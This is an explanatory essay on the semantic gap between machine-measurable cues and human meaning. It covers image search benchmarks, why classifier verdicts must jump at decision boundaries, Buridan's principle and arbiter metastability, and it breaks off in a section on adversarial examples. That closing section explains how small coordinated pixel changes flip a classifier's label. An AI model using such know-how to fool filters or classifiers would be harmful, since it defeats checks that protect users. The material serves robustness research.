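# The Semantic Gap: Reading Meaning from Cues That Can Be Faked

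## What the semantic gap is

The semantic gap is the difference between what a computer can extract from data and what the data mean to a person in a particular situation. Research on image search made the phrase well known. A program can measure the colours and edges of a photograph exactly, but someone searching a picture archive wants a wedding, a city before the war, or something that will look right beside an article about loneliness, none of which is a colour or an edge. The gap also exists in other kinds of data. A bank has to infer from a list of transactions whether a thief is using a card, and a website has to infer from an account's history whether its owner took money for a review, because the records don't contain the answer.

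### The semantic gap and the sensory gap

The usual definition comes from Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, a review from 2000 that covers 200 works on searching pictures by their content. They define the gap as the difference between what a program can extract from the visual data and "the interpretation that the same data have ...". Because the definition includes the user and the situation, the same search engine may have a wide gap for a picture editor and hardly any for a stamp collector. Smeulders and colleagues blamed most of the disappointments with early systems on designers who had not recognised this.

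They distinguished it from a second problem, the sensory gap, which lies between an object in the world and the information in a description computed from a recording of it. Different solid objects can produce identical flat images. A ball and a coin facing the camera, both lit from behind, produce the same black disc, and no program or person could tell from the disc alone which object made it. Clutter, odd lighting and objects that block each other cause the same kind of uncertainty, which is worst when nobody knows how the recording was made.

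The semantic gap can exist even when the recording is perfect. Two people can agree that a photograph shows a wristwatch with a leather strap and still want different things when they submit it to a search engine. *MMIntentFlow* (2026), which describes image search at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, sorts such requests by what would count as an answer. One user wants the same watch with one feature changed. Another wants to know how long leather straps last, and a note about a different watch can answer that if the material and wear are comparable. The scheme has six kinds of request that the system can act on, and another category for cases where the picture and text together do not establish what the user wants.

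A photograph of a man with both arms raised can have both a sensory gap and a semantic gap. The camera may fail to capture something in his hand, which is a sensory problem, and he may be surrendering or celebrating, which is a semantic one. A second camera or a better lens helps with the hand. Interpreting the gesture requires knowing what is going on around him and what the person asking counts as surrender.

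### Narrow and broad domains

The width of the gap depends largely on which pictures a system has to handle. Smeulders and colleagues call a domain narrow if it has "limited and predictable variability in all relevant aspects of its appearance". Their example is a collection of lithographs photographed from the front, under white light, with nothing in the way. Portraits taken from the front against a plain background are also a narrow domain. The same faces in a street crowd are a broader one, because light, angle and obstruction also vary. In a fully broad domain, appearance varies unpredictably and without limit, even among pictures that mean the same thing. The broadest collection they could name was the set of all images on the internet.

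The gap is wider in broad domains for two reasons. First, in a narrow domain the designer can write down what is known about the subject (a teapot has a spout, a face has a certain geometry), which makes it much easier to infer meaning from measurements, but a comparable model of everything on the internet would need an enormous number of variables. Second, pictures in a broad domain usually have several meanings at once, and any description is partial.

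A designer can try to avoid this problem by using measurements that don't change with the recording conditions. Hue, for instance, stays the same when an object turns relative to the light, while raw red, green and blue values do not. But if a measurement doesn't change with some condition, it can't be used to detect differences in that condition. Smeulders and colleagues point out that a measurement can tolerate so much variation that it no longer distinguishes objects at all. Designers need the most tolerance in broad domains, which also have the most things to tell apart.

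*Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) restates the scale using three search tasks. Duplicate retrieval looks for edited copies of one photograph. The gap almost vanishes in this task because the system needs only a list of permitted changes, such as cropping and rotation. Instance retrieval looks for other photographs of the same object, such as a particular building. Semantic retrieval looks for pictures of the same category, which can be anything a user has in mind. In the 2000 review, breadth depended mainly on the collection of pictures, but here it depends on what the user is searching for. The same holiday album can be a narrow domain for someone removing duplicates and a very broad one for someone looking for melancholy.

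Both versions are useful to a builder because both can be changed. The builder can keep the camera and lighting constant, or ask a smaller question. Smeulders and colleagues recommended using examples and back-and-forth with the user to find out which narrow domain they have in mind, then fitting the engine to it. But a domain stays predictable, and therefore narrow, only while nobody has a reason to produce surprising inputs.

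### The phrase outside image search

Elsewhere in computing, people use "semantic gap" for almost any mismatch between two descriptions of the same thing. Andreas Hein, writing about multidisciplinary engineering projects, defined it in 2010 as "the difference in meaning between constructs formed within different representation systems". One pair of such constructs is a customer's account of what a payroll system should do and the program a contractor writes. Another is a company's idea of an "order" and the four database tables that hold it. In security monitoring, an example is the raw memory that an outside monitor reads and the running programs that the memory represents.

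Hein's definition is wider than the one from 2000 because it also covers mismatches between two formal descriptions, which no person needs to interpret. Such a mismatch can be harmless. For example, a compiler translates a program from a high-level language into machine code without human help, and the machine code computes the same thing even though it looks nothing like the original. The mismatch causes problems when one of the descriptions depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. A computer can carry out a request for "every file with *invoice* in its name" as written, but not one for "every file I would be sorry to lose", and the user might also have difficulty spelling out the rule for the second request.

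### What undecidability shows

A common argument holds that three mathematical results prove the gap can never close. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide which programs have such a property. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that if a formal system is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program could list, then there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor refute. People can express things in ordinary language that no formal procedure can decide, the argument goes, so a formal machine will always fall short of what people mean.

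The theorems do rule out a universal checker that takes any program and any description of what it should do and always returns the right verdict. This matters in practice when the thing to be classified is itself a program. Rice's theorem covers, for example, the question of whether an arbitrary piece of software will ever delete a user's files. But one can decide whether the software deletes a file within its first million steps by running it for that long and looking. A checker can also answer "don't know" on hard cases and be right on all the others, and engineers often prove particular programs correct.

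The theorems settle very little about perception. There are 2 to the power of 24 million possible photographs with a million pixels and 24 bits per pixel, which is a huge but finite number. For a given user and situation, a table could in principle list the label that the user would give each photograph. A program that looks up answers in a finite table always halts, so no labelling of fixed-size photographs is undecidable in Turing's sense. The difficulty is in finding the right table from a limited number of examples and fitting it into a machine of reasonable size. These are problems of statistics and engineering, and researchers can make gradual progress on them, as they have since 2000.

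The argument also requires that people can do what the theorems show computers cannot, and the theorems don't establish this. Anyone can state the halting problem, but that doesn't mean they can solve it. If a computer could in principle imitate everything human brains do, then a person's reading of a photograph is also the output of a computable process. Some philosophers have argued from Gödel's theorem that minds exceed any machine, but that claim is contested and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

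A more modest version of the argument still holds, and it does not depend on undecidability. No calculation on the pixels can determine whose interpretation the system should match, so someone has to choose the user and the labels. When two different things leave the same record, as with the coin and the ball, even unlimited computing power would not distinguish them.

### How far learned models have narrowed the gap

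In 2000, image search relied on hand-designed measurements. A popular one was the colour histogram, which counts the pixels in each of a set of colour ranges. Smeulders and colleagues cite experiments in which histograms with 64 ranges could tell apart at most about 25,000 images. They wrote that attaching full meaning to pictures would require at least solving general object recognition from a single image, which nobody had done.

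Recognising objects would not have been enough for the people who use picture libraries. In *Facing the reality of semantic image retrieval*, Enser, Sandom and colleagues (2007) collected real requests from picture collections, along with the images that staff chose in reply. The requests often depended on time, place, the significance of an event or an abstract idea, and often nothing in the image showed these directly.

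By 2020 neural networks had made image search much better at finding the same object, but not at finding pictures that share a concept. Barz and Denzler ran a series of milestone methods on two tests. In one, the methods had to find photographs of the same Oxford building. In the other, they searched 25,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a result counted as right if it shared a concept such as "sunset" or "portrait" with the query picture. Scores on the buildings rose steadily from method to method, while scores on the concepts fell slightly, probably because researchers had tuned the networks for the fine detail that distinguishes one façade from another, which is of little help in matching concepts. Barz and Denzler concluded that the semantic gap had, if anything, grown, and they blamed much of this on the lack of an agreed test. *SearchAD* (2026), which presents a collection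 of rare scenes for self-driving cars, still describes semantic retrieval as relatively underexplored, probably because relevance is subjective and good benchmarks are scarce.

The finding is now out of date. From 2021 the field moved to models like CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures on the web to give images and texts positions, called embeddings, in a common space. A photograph lands near a sentence that describes it, so a user can search with ordinary words and the system returns the nearest pictures.

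The most informative recent measurement comes from *PhotoBench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 3,582 images and 1,188 queries. The researchers built it from complete photo albums that they bought from consenting owners, and they kept the time and location records. Each query is tagged with the kind of information needed to answer it. They compared embedding models with agents, which here are language models that can call an image search, a filter on time and place, and a face search. The figures below show the percentage of the right photographs that appeared in the first ten results, averaged over each group of systems.

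| What the query depends on | Embedding models | Agents with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| Time or place | 7.2 | 57.9 |
| Who is shown | 11.7 | 75.1 |
| Time or place, and who is shown | 12.0 | 60.2 |
| All three | 51.4 | 37.5 |

On queries that depend on appearance, current systems far outperform the hand-made measurements of 2000. Pixels do not carry a date, but this missing information cannot fully explain the collapse in the second row. Xu and colleagues also tested systems that first turn each photograph into a written caption that includes time and location. These systems scored only 7.9 on the same queries. They had the information, but they matched by overall resemblance, which is a poor way to enforce a condition like "in 2025". An explicit filter does enforce it. When the researchers gave their best agent the time-and-place tool in addition to image search,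 its score on these queries rose from 2.6 to 54.7, on a scale that accounts for both missed photographs and wrong ones.

In the last row, the embedding models surprisingly beat the agents on the queries that should be hardest for embedding models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to visual anchors. A request for pictures of someone's birthday last spring specifies a person and a date, but birthday pictures tend to contain a cake, so a model that finds cakes will find many of the right pictures without identifying the person or the date. If this explanation is right, part of the 51.4 comes from a correlation that happens to hold in these albums. Anyone judging a classifier should want to know how much of its accuracy depends on such correlations, because a cue like a cake is easy to add to a picture.

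The agents are worse than phone search functions at recognizing when no photograph matches a query. Some queries in the test describe a plausible photograph that does not exist, such as one of a friend at a party the friend never attended. The search functions on six commercial phones correctly returned nothing for between 49 and 82 percent of these queries. The agents did so for between 7 and 35 percent, and returned pictures that did not fit for the rest.

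Searches are harder still when the evidence and the target are in different photographs. *DeepImageSearch* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the pictures of a lead singer alone on stage, from the concert that had a blue-and-white logo at the venue. The logo is not in the pictures of the singer, so the system must find the logo first, work out which event it belongs to, and then look through that event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, returned exactly the right set for 28.7 percent of queries with one image-search component and 32.0 percent with another. *PhotoCraft* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) raised the best figure to 36.9 percent by giving the same model a structured memory of its earlier steps. Deng and colleagues kept only 122 of 2,000 candidate queries and threw out any that direct matching could solve, so the scores reflect deliberately hard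 queries and are a poor guide to everyday searches. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The types of error are more informative than the scores. The largest group, between 36 and 50 percent depending on the model, came from searches that stopped too early or lost track of a condition. The second largest came from failures to tell visually similar things apart.

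Models show similar progress on figurative meaning. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Wei He, 2026) gave models a phrase such as "eye candy", stated which sense was meant, and had them choose the matching picture out of five. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. With detailed pictures, CLIP-type models were right 42.3 percent of the time, openly available models that generate text were right 61.8 percent, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were right 78.5 percent. The score for the last two rose to 91.3 percent with schematic drawings. The paper suggests that realistic detail pulls models towards the literal reading, but the drawings also differ in style and composition, so the cause remains uncertain.

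There is also some evidence on where the failures arise inside a CLIP-type model. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) studied three archives of historical photographs catalogued with standard terms. For each term, it measured whether the term's photographs lie close together in the model's space and, separately, whether the term itself lies near them. The two measures were almost unrelated. For example, photographs filed under a material clustered tightly, but the names of materials lay further from their clusters than any other kind of term. Extra training on the archives mainly moved the words closer to the pictures and did little to pull scattered pictures together. So one part of the gap is more like a vocabulary problem, which more training can reduce. The other part, which the extra training reduced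 much less, arises because things people group under one idea need not look alike.

### The reviewer example

All these systems draw conclusions from evidence, and that evidence can be insufficient. An example with a single number shows the consequences.

A website's operators want to tell genuine reviewers from paid ones. They have an activity score from 0 to 10 for each account. The score is the *cue*, anything the system can observe and use as evidence. The *semantic state*, or state for short, is the fact of interest that the cue stands for, in this case whether the account's owner takes money for reviews. Half the accounts are genuine and half are paid. Scores are spread evenly from 4 to 10 for genuine accounts and from 0 to 6 for paid ones.

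A *classifier* is a rule that takes cues and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Here the rule labels an account genuine if its score is 5 or more, and paid otherwise. The score at which the label changes, 5, is the *decision boundary*. Suppose there are 600 accounts, 300 of each kind. Genuine scores cover a range of six points, so one sixth of the genuine accounts, 50 of them, fall between 4 and 5 and are wrongly labeled paid. Likewise, 50 paid accounts fall between 5 and 6 and are wrongly labeled genuine. The rule labels the other 500 correctly, or five accounts in six.

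No other rule that uses only this score would do better. Every account below 4 is paid and every account above 6 is genuine, so the score is enough to classify them. Between 4 and 6 there are 100 accounts of each kind, with scores spread in the same way, so a score of 5.9 is no better evidence of honesty than a score of 4.1. Any rule based only on the score will get half of those 200 accounts wrong on average. The obstacle is missing information, not undecidability or difficult computation. The score doesn't show which kind of account it came from, just as the black disc doesn't show whether it came from a coin or a ball. To do better, the site would need a second cue, as the photo searches needed the time stamp. The figure of five in six also assumes that nobody adjusts a score to suit the rule.

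The semantic gap itself arises one step earlier, with the word "paid". People would disagree about whether a reviewer who keeps a free sample counts as paid. The website has to decide this before it can determine which of its 600 labels are right.

The site must also make a *decision* based on the label, which is whether to publish the review, hide it, or hold it for a member of staff to read. Accuracy alone does not determine where the cut-off should go, since every cut-off from 4 to 6 gives 100 errors. At 4, the site accepts every genuine reviewer but also 100 paid ones, while at 6 it rejects every paid reviewer but also 100 genuine ones.

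## Why a verdict drawn from continuous cues must jump

The website's rule labels an account that scores 4.99 "paid" and one that scores 5.01 "genuine", although the two have behaved almost identically. People often complain in such cases that the mapping from cues to meaning "is not continuous". A rule is continuous at an input if small enough changes to that input barely change the output. This complaint can mean three different things, each with a different remedy.

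### Three meanings of "not continuous"

The jump may come from the use of discrete labels. If a rule assigns at least two different labels across a connected range of inputs (one where you can move gradually from any input to any other without leaving the range), the label must change abruptly somewhere. This is a theorem, so better training data or a larger model can't prevent the jump.

The same cues may go with different states in different contexts. In that case there is no mapping from cues to states, continuous or discontinuous, because a mapping gives each input exactly one output. *SameFact* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to safety facts, contains 300 pairs of situations with the same task, the same earlier observations and the same proposed action. One further fact makes the action safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. Without that fact, each pair becomes a single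 input with two correct labels. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) includes cases where an image and a sentence are harmless separately but unsafe together, and others where one of them looks unsafe alone but the combination is safe. A filter that reads only the sentence has to give the same verdict whatever the picture shows, so it will be wrong for some pictures. The remedy is to add the missing context to the cues. If that is impossible, the most a system can do is report how often each state occurs with the cues it has.

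The complaint may also be that a learned rule jumps where the meaning does not, so that a change to the input that nobody would notice flips the label. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. The theorem about labels doesn't establish how many of these a particular classifier has or how bad they are, so both must be measured. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), for instance, assumes that classifiers are discontinuous functions and studies how the size of the model relates to how stable their labels can be.

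### The proof

With a single cue, repeated halving is enough to prove the theorem. Suppose a rule labels a score of 4 paid and a score of 6 genuine. The midpoint, 5, has one of the two labels, so the ends of one half still have different labels. That half can be cut in the same way. After 20 cuts, the ends are less than two millionths of a point apart and their labels still differ. If the cutting continues forever, the intervals close in on a single score. Whichever label that score has, some scores arbitrarily close to it have the other, so the rule is not continuous there. The website's rule jumps at 5. A different rule could jump at another score, or at several, but it has to jump at least once.

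With many cues, the halving works along a path between two inputs with different labels. Branicky (1993) proves a general version in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*. If a rule uses two labels on a connected set of inputs, then for any distance, however small, some pair of inputs closer together than that has different labels.

The argument also holds for digital cues, which change in steps rather than continuously. A photograph with a million pixels has three million colour values, each from 0 to 255. Changing one value by one level at a time can turn any such photograph into any other in at most 765 million steps. If the first and last photographs have different labels, the label changes at some step, and the photographs on either side of that step differ by one level of one colour in one pixel. Every classifier that uses at least two labels has such a pair, including one that makes no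 mistakes and a person who has to label every picture, so finding one is not evidence of a defect.

The distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary is its *margin*. In the reviewer example, an account with a score of 7 has a margin of 2, and one with a score of 5.1 has a margin of 0.1. A buyer might want a guarantee that every input has a margin of at least some fixed size. Hornischer (2026) shows in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that on a connected range, only a useless rule, which gives every input the same label, can satisfy this. Any two inputs can be connected by a chain in which each input lies within the guaranteed margin of the next. Each input in the chain must have the same label as the next, so the two inputs at the ends must also share a label.

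A weaker guarantee would let the margin vary from input to input, as long as it is never zero. Hornischer points out that this is very easy to meet for any one label. If a network computes a continuous score and answers "stop sign" whenever the score is above 0.9, then every "stop sign" answer has some margin, however the network was trained. That margin might be smaller than the computer can represent, so it is more useful to know how large the margins are on inputs that actually occur. Turnbull and Čevora (2023) reach a similar view in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*. They accept that a boundary must exist but want a randomly chosen input to be unlikely to lie near it. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, propose that the designer should specify where stability matters, for example by requiring stable labels for clear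 stop signs but tolerating errors on signs in extremely poor weather.

### Classes with a gap between them

The proof requires a connected range, and the inputs that occur in practice may not form one. If paid accounts in the reviewer example scored from 0 to 4 and genuine ones from 6 to 10, a continuous rule could label every account correctly. The rule would subtract 5 from the score, then replace anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. The result varies continuously with the score and equals −1 for every paid account and 1 for every genuine one.

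*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives a construction that works for any number of cues. Suppose every genuine account is at least 2*r* away from every paid one. For any input, take the distance to the nearest paid account, subtract the distance to the nearest genuine account, and divide by 2*r*. For a genuine account, the first distance is at least 2*r* and the second is zero, so the result is at least 1. For a paid account, it is at most −1. Moving an input changes each distance by no more than the amount moved, so the result changes by at most 1/*r* per unit. An account moved by less than *r* in any direction therefore keeps the correct sign, and so the correct label.

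They also measured the gaps in four standard image collections. They scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single value. The middle column below shows how much researchers typically let an attacker change each value when testing classifiers on these images.

| Collection | Change allowed in attack tests | Smallest gap between training images of different classes |
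|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

A handful of images in the last two collections were extremely noisy or appeared twice under different labels. Apart from these, every gap is more than twice the allowed change, so some rule can label all the remaining images correctly and withstand every attack of the usual size.

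A robust rule can exist even if no one can learn it from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of training set, there are families of problems where a perfectly robust rule exists and a learner can easily reach 100 percent accuracy on unaltered inputs, but every learning method averages below 51 percent once an attacker may alter them. These problems are constructed for the proof, and real ones may be easier.

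A more serious limitation for anyone facing fakers is that the gap is a property of the collection. Yang and colleagues say that some dogs may well look like cats, but that such pictures mostly don't occur in these clean datasets. Anybody can make one by blending a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Varying the blend from all dog to all cat gives a connected range of pictures, and every rule that labels the two ends differently has to jump somewhere along it.

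The gap on the website may be just as fragile. Paid accounts may score no higher than 4 only because paid reviewers have had no reason to be more active. If they learn that the cut-off is 5, an account at 4 needs just one more point to reach it. The old data also don't show where in the gap to put the cut-off. Any value between 4 and 6 labels all the past accounts correctly, so these values look equally good until an account scores 5.

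### Replacing the label with a score

The system could instead output a probability, which the proof doesn't cover because probabilities can change by small amounts. Many systems already compute something similar. Networks built from ReLU units, a very common component, are continuous functions, and *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they cannot cut a connected set of inputs into separate pieces. A program makes the cut afterwards, when it turns the network's numbers into a label.

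A continuous score can still be steep. Suppose it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the cue moves by 0.5. Its average slope is 1.6, so its slope must be at least 1.6 somewhere. At a slope of 1.6, an error of 0.05 in measuring the cue shifts the score by about 0.08, which is tolerable. If the same rise took place over 0.005, the slope would have to reach 160, and the score would seem to jump to anyone who measures the cue to the nearest hundredth. Turnbull and Čevora expect steep slopes at the boundary whenever the classes themselves are sharply defined. They would judge a system by whether it is certain in clear cases and uncertain in unclear ones.

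An accurate probability can also jump by itself. In the original reviewer example, the probability that an account is genuine is 0 below a score of 4, one half between 4 and 6, and 1 above 6. It jumps at 4 and 6 because the two ranges of scores have sharp ends. If the scores instead followed bell curves with the same averages and spread as before, with paid accounts averaging 3 and genuine ones 7, the probability would rise smoothly from 0.21 at a score of 4 to 0.79 at a score of 6, and its slope would never be more than a third per point.

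The site still has to decide what to do with this probability. Suppose it publishes a review immediately if the account is at least 90 percent likely to be genuine, and otherwise leaves it to the staff. The probability reaches 90 percent at an activity score of about 6.65. The jump is now in the site's action instead of the label, because a review from an account scoring 6.66 is published immediately while one from an account scoring 6.64 has to wait.

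The jump disappears only if the action also comes in degrees. A site that displays average ratings could count a review from an account with a 0.6 probability of being genuine as six tenths of a review, so the review's weight would change smoothly with the probability. But a bank can't usefully approve six tenths of a payment. The site could also publish each review at random, with a probability equal to its account's chance of being genuine. The chance of publication would then be continuous, but two identical accounts could get opposite results.

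### When the state itself is graded

So far the example has assumed that an account is either paid or not, and that only the evidence is a matter of degree. Sometimes the state is also a matter of degree. Hornischer compares the chain proof with an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about someone who feels cold at dawn and gradually warms up until they feel hot at noon. Williamson's argument concerns what the person can know about feeling cold, but his example also illustrates a state with no obvious edge. A classifier that labels every moment of the morning "cold" or "not cold" has to switch labels at some particular millisecond, even though nothing noticeable happens to the person then.

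Either the card's owner or a thief is making a payment, with nothing in between, but the bank's evidence may change gradually from one transaction to the next.

Designers can find out which kind of problem they have by imagining that they know every relevant fact about a borderline case. If they would then know the answer, as with whether a reviewer received money, the state is discrete and the uncertainty comes from the cues. If they would still hesitate, as with whether a free sample "significantly" influenced the review, the state is graded or the label is vague.

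What an error near the boundary means depends on whether the underlying state is graded or discrete. If it is graded, cases just either side of the boundary differ very little, and reporting the underlying quantity may be better than reporting a label. If it is discrete, a paid account with a score of 5.1 is just as much a paid account as one with a score of 1, and publishing its review does just as much harm.

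People also set cutoffs on continuous quantities on purpose. Age increases continuously, but many laws treat a person differently from the eighteenth birthday, and the verdict of a system applying such a law should jump there. Other jumps are by-products of the labelling scheme. Turnbull and Čevora discuss a photograph of a cat and a dog. If the system can give only one label, small changes can switch it from one animal to the other, but this particular instability goes away if the system can answer "cat" and "dog" separately.

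### Buridan's principle

A physical device may be unable to reproduce a jump in the mathematical rule it applies. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) argues that a device cannot always make a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. Lamport, a computer scientist, wrote the paper in 1984 and had trouble publishing it. Lamport later wrote that one reviewer for *Science* thought it was of major philosophical importance and another thought it might be an elaborate joke.

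The name comes from an old puzzle about a donkey, or ass, that stands exactly between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose one bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the donkey stays at a bale once it gets there. If it starts at 0, it is still at 0 a month later, and if it starts at 1, it is still at 1. If its position after a month depends continuously on its starting point, that position must take every value between 0 and 1 as the starting point varies between them. So there is a range of starting points, possibly an extremely narrow one, from which the donkey has not reached either bale after a month. The same holds for any other length of time.

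In Lamport's modern example, a driver stops at a railway crossing with no gate and must decide whether to cross before the train arrives. A driver who reaches the stop sign early enough is across when the train arrives, and one who reaches it after the train has arrived was still on the near side at that moment. If the car's position when the train arrives depends continuously on when the driver reached the sign, then some arrival time puts the car in the middle of the track. Because the track has width, a whole range of times leaves the car on it. In practice the driver would start, hesitate, brake and start again. A crossing gate makes it less likely that the car is caught on the track but cannot rule it out, because a gate that comes down on a hesitating car may slow it enough to leave it in front of the train.

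One suggested way out is random noise, since a ball balanced on a knife edge always falls off eventually. Lamport replies that noise makes it impossible to trap the donkey deliberately but not to trap it by accident, because a random push can move the ball towards the balance point as easily as away from it. Another suggestion is that the driver should stop when unsure, but then the driver has to decide whether the situation counts as unsure, and that decision has borderline cases too. Branicky makes the same point about a device with a third output that means "I don't know". A default action at a deadline has the same problem, because something must determine whether the decision came in time. In 2008 an op-ed in the *New York Times* proposed settling very close elections by a coin toss, but the parties would go to court over whether the result was close enough for the toss. Lamport considers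 the proposal a similar mistake, though not exactly an instance of the principle.

Stopping can help if the driver does it gradually. Lamport describes a car heading for a tree in the middle of the road. A driver who keeps up speed has to choose left or right before reaching the tree, and for some starting positions will hit it. A driver who slows down more the closer the car's course comes to the tree, and stops completely if necessary, will never hit it, but in rare cases may wait in front of it for a long time. This driver avoids the crash by giving up the time limit on the decision, which is possible only where waiting is safe, unlike on a railway track.

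The principle assumes that the device's later state varies continuously with its earlier one. Lamport notes that this follows from known mathematics if reasonable ordinary differential equations describe the device, but that there seems to be no equally general result for partial differential equations. Some quantum measurements have only discrete outcomes, so a quantum device might be an exception to the principle. Lamport analyses one such device, which reads a signal from the spin of an electron, and finds that the electron can miss both detectors, though this single case is not a general proof. Branicky warns against leaving the continuity assumption unstated, since some reasonable models that mix continuous quantities with discrete switches allow a perfect decision device on paper. No experiment can confirm that a decision might take unlimited time. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, first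 written in 1976, Lamport and Palais (2017) conclude only that if a continuous theory closely approximates the device, the device must occasionally take far longer than usual.

### Slow decisions and wrong decisions

Computer designers know this as the arbiter problem. An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of two signals came first. If they arrive almost together, the circuit can enter a metastable state, with a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1. Some parts of the machine may then read the voltage as 0 while others read it as 1. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, describes a spacecraft that destroyed its own power supply in ground tests because two circuits had read the same signal differently.

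Designers can't prevent metastability, so they give the circuit time to settle. A small imbalance in the circuit grows exponentially until it reaches a 0 or 1, so halving the initial imbalance adds a fixed delay rather than doubling the wait. As a result, the chance that a circuit still hasn't settled falls exponentially with time.

Ginosar's figures show how much allowing time to settle helps. In a typical chip with a billion clock cycles a second, one circuit may become metastable two million times a second. If the designer allows one cycle for it to settle, the average time between failures is 4 × 10²⁹ years. At low voltage and high temperature, which are unfavourable conditions, a circuit allowed one cycle fails every minute or two. Allowing two cycles extends the time between failures to about a month, and allowing three extends it to roughly a thousand years.

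Most of a computer's decisions avoid the problem because their inputs have a gap between them. A memory register has either a voltage in the range for 0 or one in the range for 1, and the machine never reads it while it is changing. Classes that are far apart avoid the problem for the same reason, but circuit designers enforce the gap in a register, and nobody enforces one between cats and dogs. The difficulty returns when the machine takes input from the outside world, for instance when a camera converts light into numbers. By the time a classifier compares a stored score with 5, the hardware has already dealt with that difficulty, so the comparison takes a fixed number of cycles, though the label still jumps at 5.

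A decision can therefore be quick but wrong, or slow even when any answer would have been right. In the arbiter problem, it hardly matters which signal the circuit selects, as long as it selects one in time. The website's rule labels accounts immediately but gets one in six wrong. Extra time almost eliminates the arbiter's failures, but it doesn't help the site label an account with a score of 5.1 correctly unless the site uses that time to collect another cue.

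The same distinction applies to people. A driver killed by a train at a crossing may have misjudged its speed, or may have had time to cross or to wait but failed to choose between them. Lamport points out that investigators naturally assume the driver misjudged or didn't see the train. As far as Lamport knew, nobody had considered indecision as a cause, so there is no estimate of how often it happens.

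## Testing a learned classifier for jumps that the meaning does not make

Every classifier with two labels separates some nearly identical inputs, so a test must measure how many ordinary inputs lie close to a boundary and whether people would see any change of meaning there. *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google made a neural network label a photograph of a yellow school bus "ostrich" in 2013 by making changes too faint for a person to see. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input changed in a way that alters its label but not its meaning.

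### Measuring the size of a change

A tester can't compute whether the meaning has stayed the same, because that is the judgement the classifier is supposed to automate. Testers usually get round this by allowing only changes so small that nobody would dispute that the meaning is the same. Most researchers limit the largest change to any single value. A limit of "8/255" lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) note in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that an attack can succeed with only 2 levels. The other common measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

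In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) write the attacker's task as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change, under a chosen measure, that gives the input a label from a chosen set. The set can hold one target label or every label except the current one. They also allow a mask over the parts of the picture that the attacker can't change, such as everything in a portrait except the glasses.

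Some label changes don't matter. In *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) would count an attack as successful if it made a classifier label a mug "turnip", but not if the label were "cup". Dreossi and colleagues add that a wrong label may not harm the system that uses the classifier. For example, a car with no reason to stop will drive on even if it misreads a parking sign.

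For cues other than pixels, a single measure of the size of a change can mislead. One more day of account age gives a review site no information about the state, while one more payment from a seller may be enough to determine it. For these cues, a tester has to list the changes that don't affect the state instead of relying on a distance.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier reads greyscale photographs of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, which is +0.001 for half the pixels and −0.001 for the other half, and adds up the results. It labels the photograph "dog" if the total is above 0 and "cat" otherwise. One photograph of a dog has a total of 15, so its pixels with positive weights are on average 3 levels brighter than those with negative weights.

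If we lower every positive pixel by 2 levels and raise every negative pixel by 2 (assuming none is too close to black or white to change that much), each change takes 0.002 off the total, and 10,000 of them take off 20. The total falls to −5, and the label becomes "cat". Anything over 1.5 levels per pixel would have been enough, so the photograph's margin is 1.5 levels.

The attack works because all the changes move the total in the same direction. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 2 levels, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically move by about 0.2. That is less than the 0.255 it moves when a single pixel turns from black to white. The coordinated effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random effect grows only with the square root of that number, so in a photograph with a million pixels the coordinated effect is a thousand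 times the random one.

Whether a change counts as small also depends on how it is measured. Turning one pixel from black to white is 170 times as big as moving every pixel by 1.5 levels, if size means the largest change to any single pixel. In straight-line distance, the two changes measure 255 and 150, so the first is only 1.7 times as big.

Most neural networks are nearly linear over a small enough region. Attack programs exploit this by estimating how the output responds to each pixel and then taking many small coordinated steps.

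### Why learned classifiers are so easy to flip

One explanation is that the classifier relies on cues that predict the label but are easy to overwrite. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued this in 2019. They call a feature robust if it survives small changes to the pixels, as a dog's floppy ear does. A non-robust feature might be a pattern that "gives away the true class, but is very faint", as Ilyas told Communications of the ACM. The 3-level difference in brightness above is a non-robust feature.

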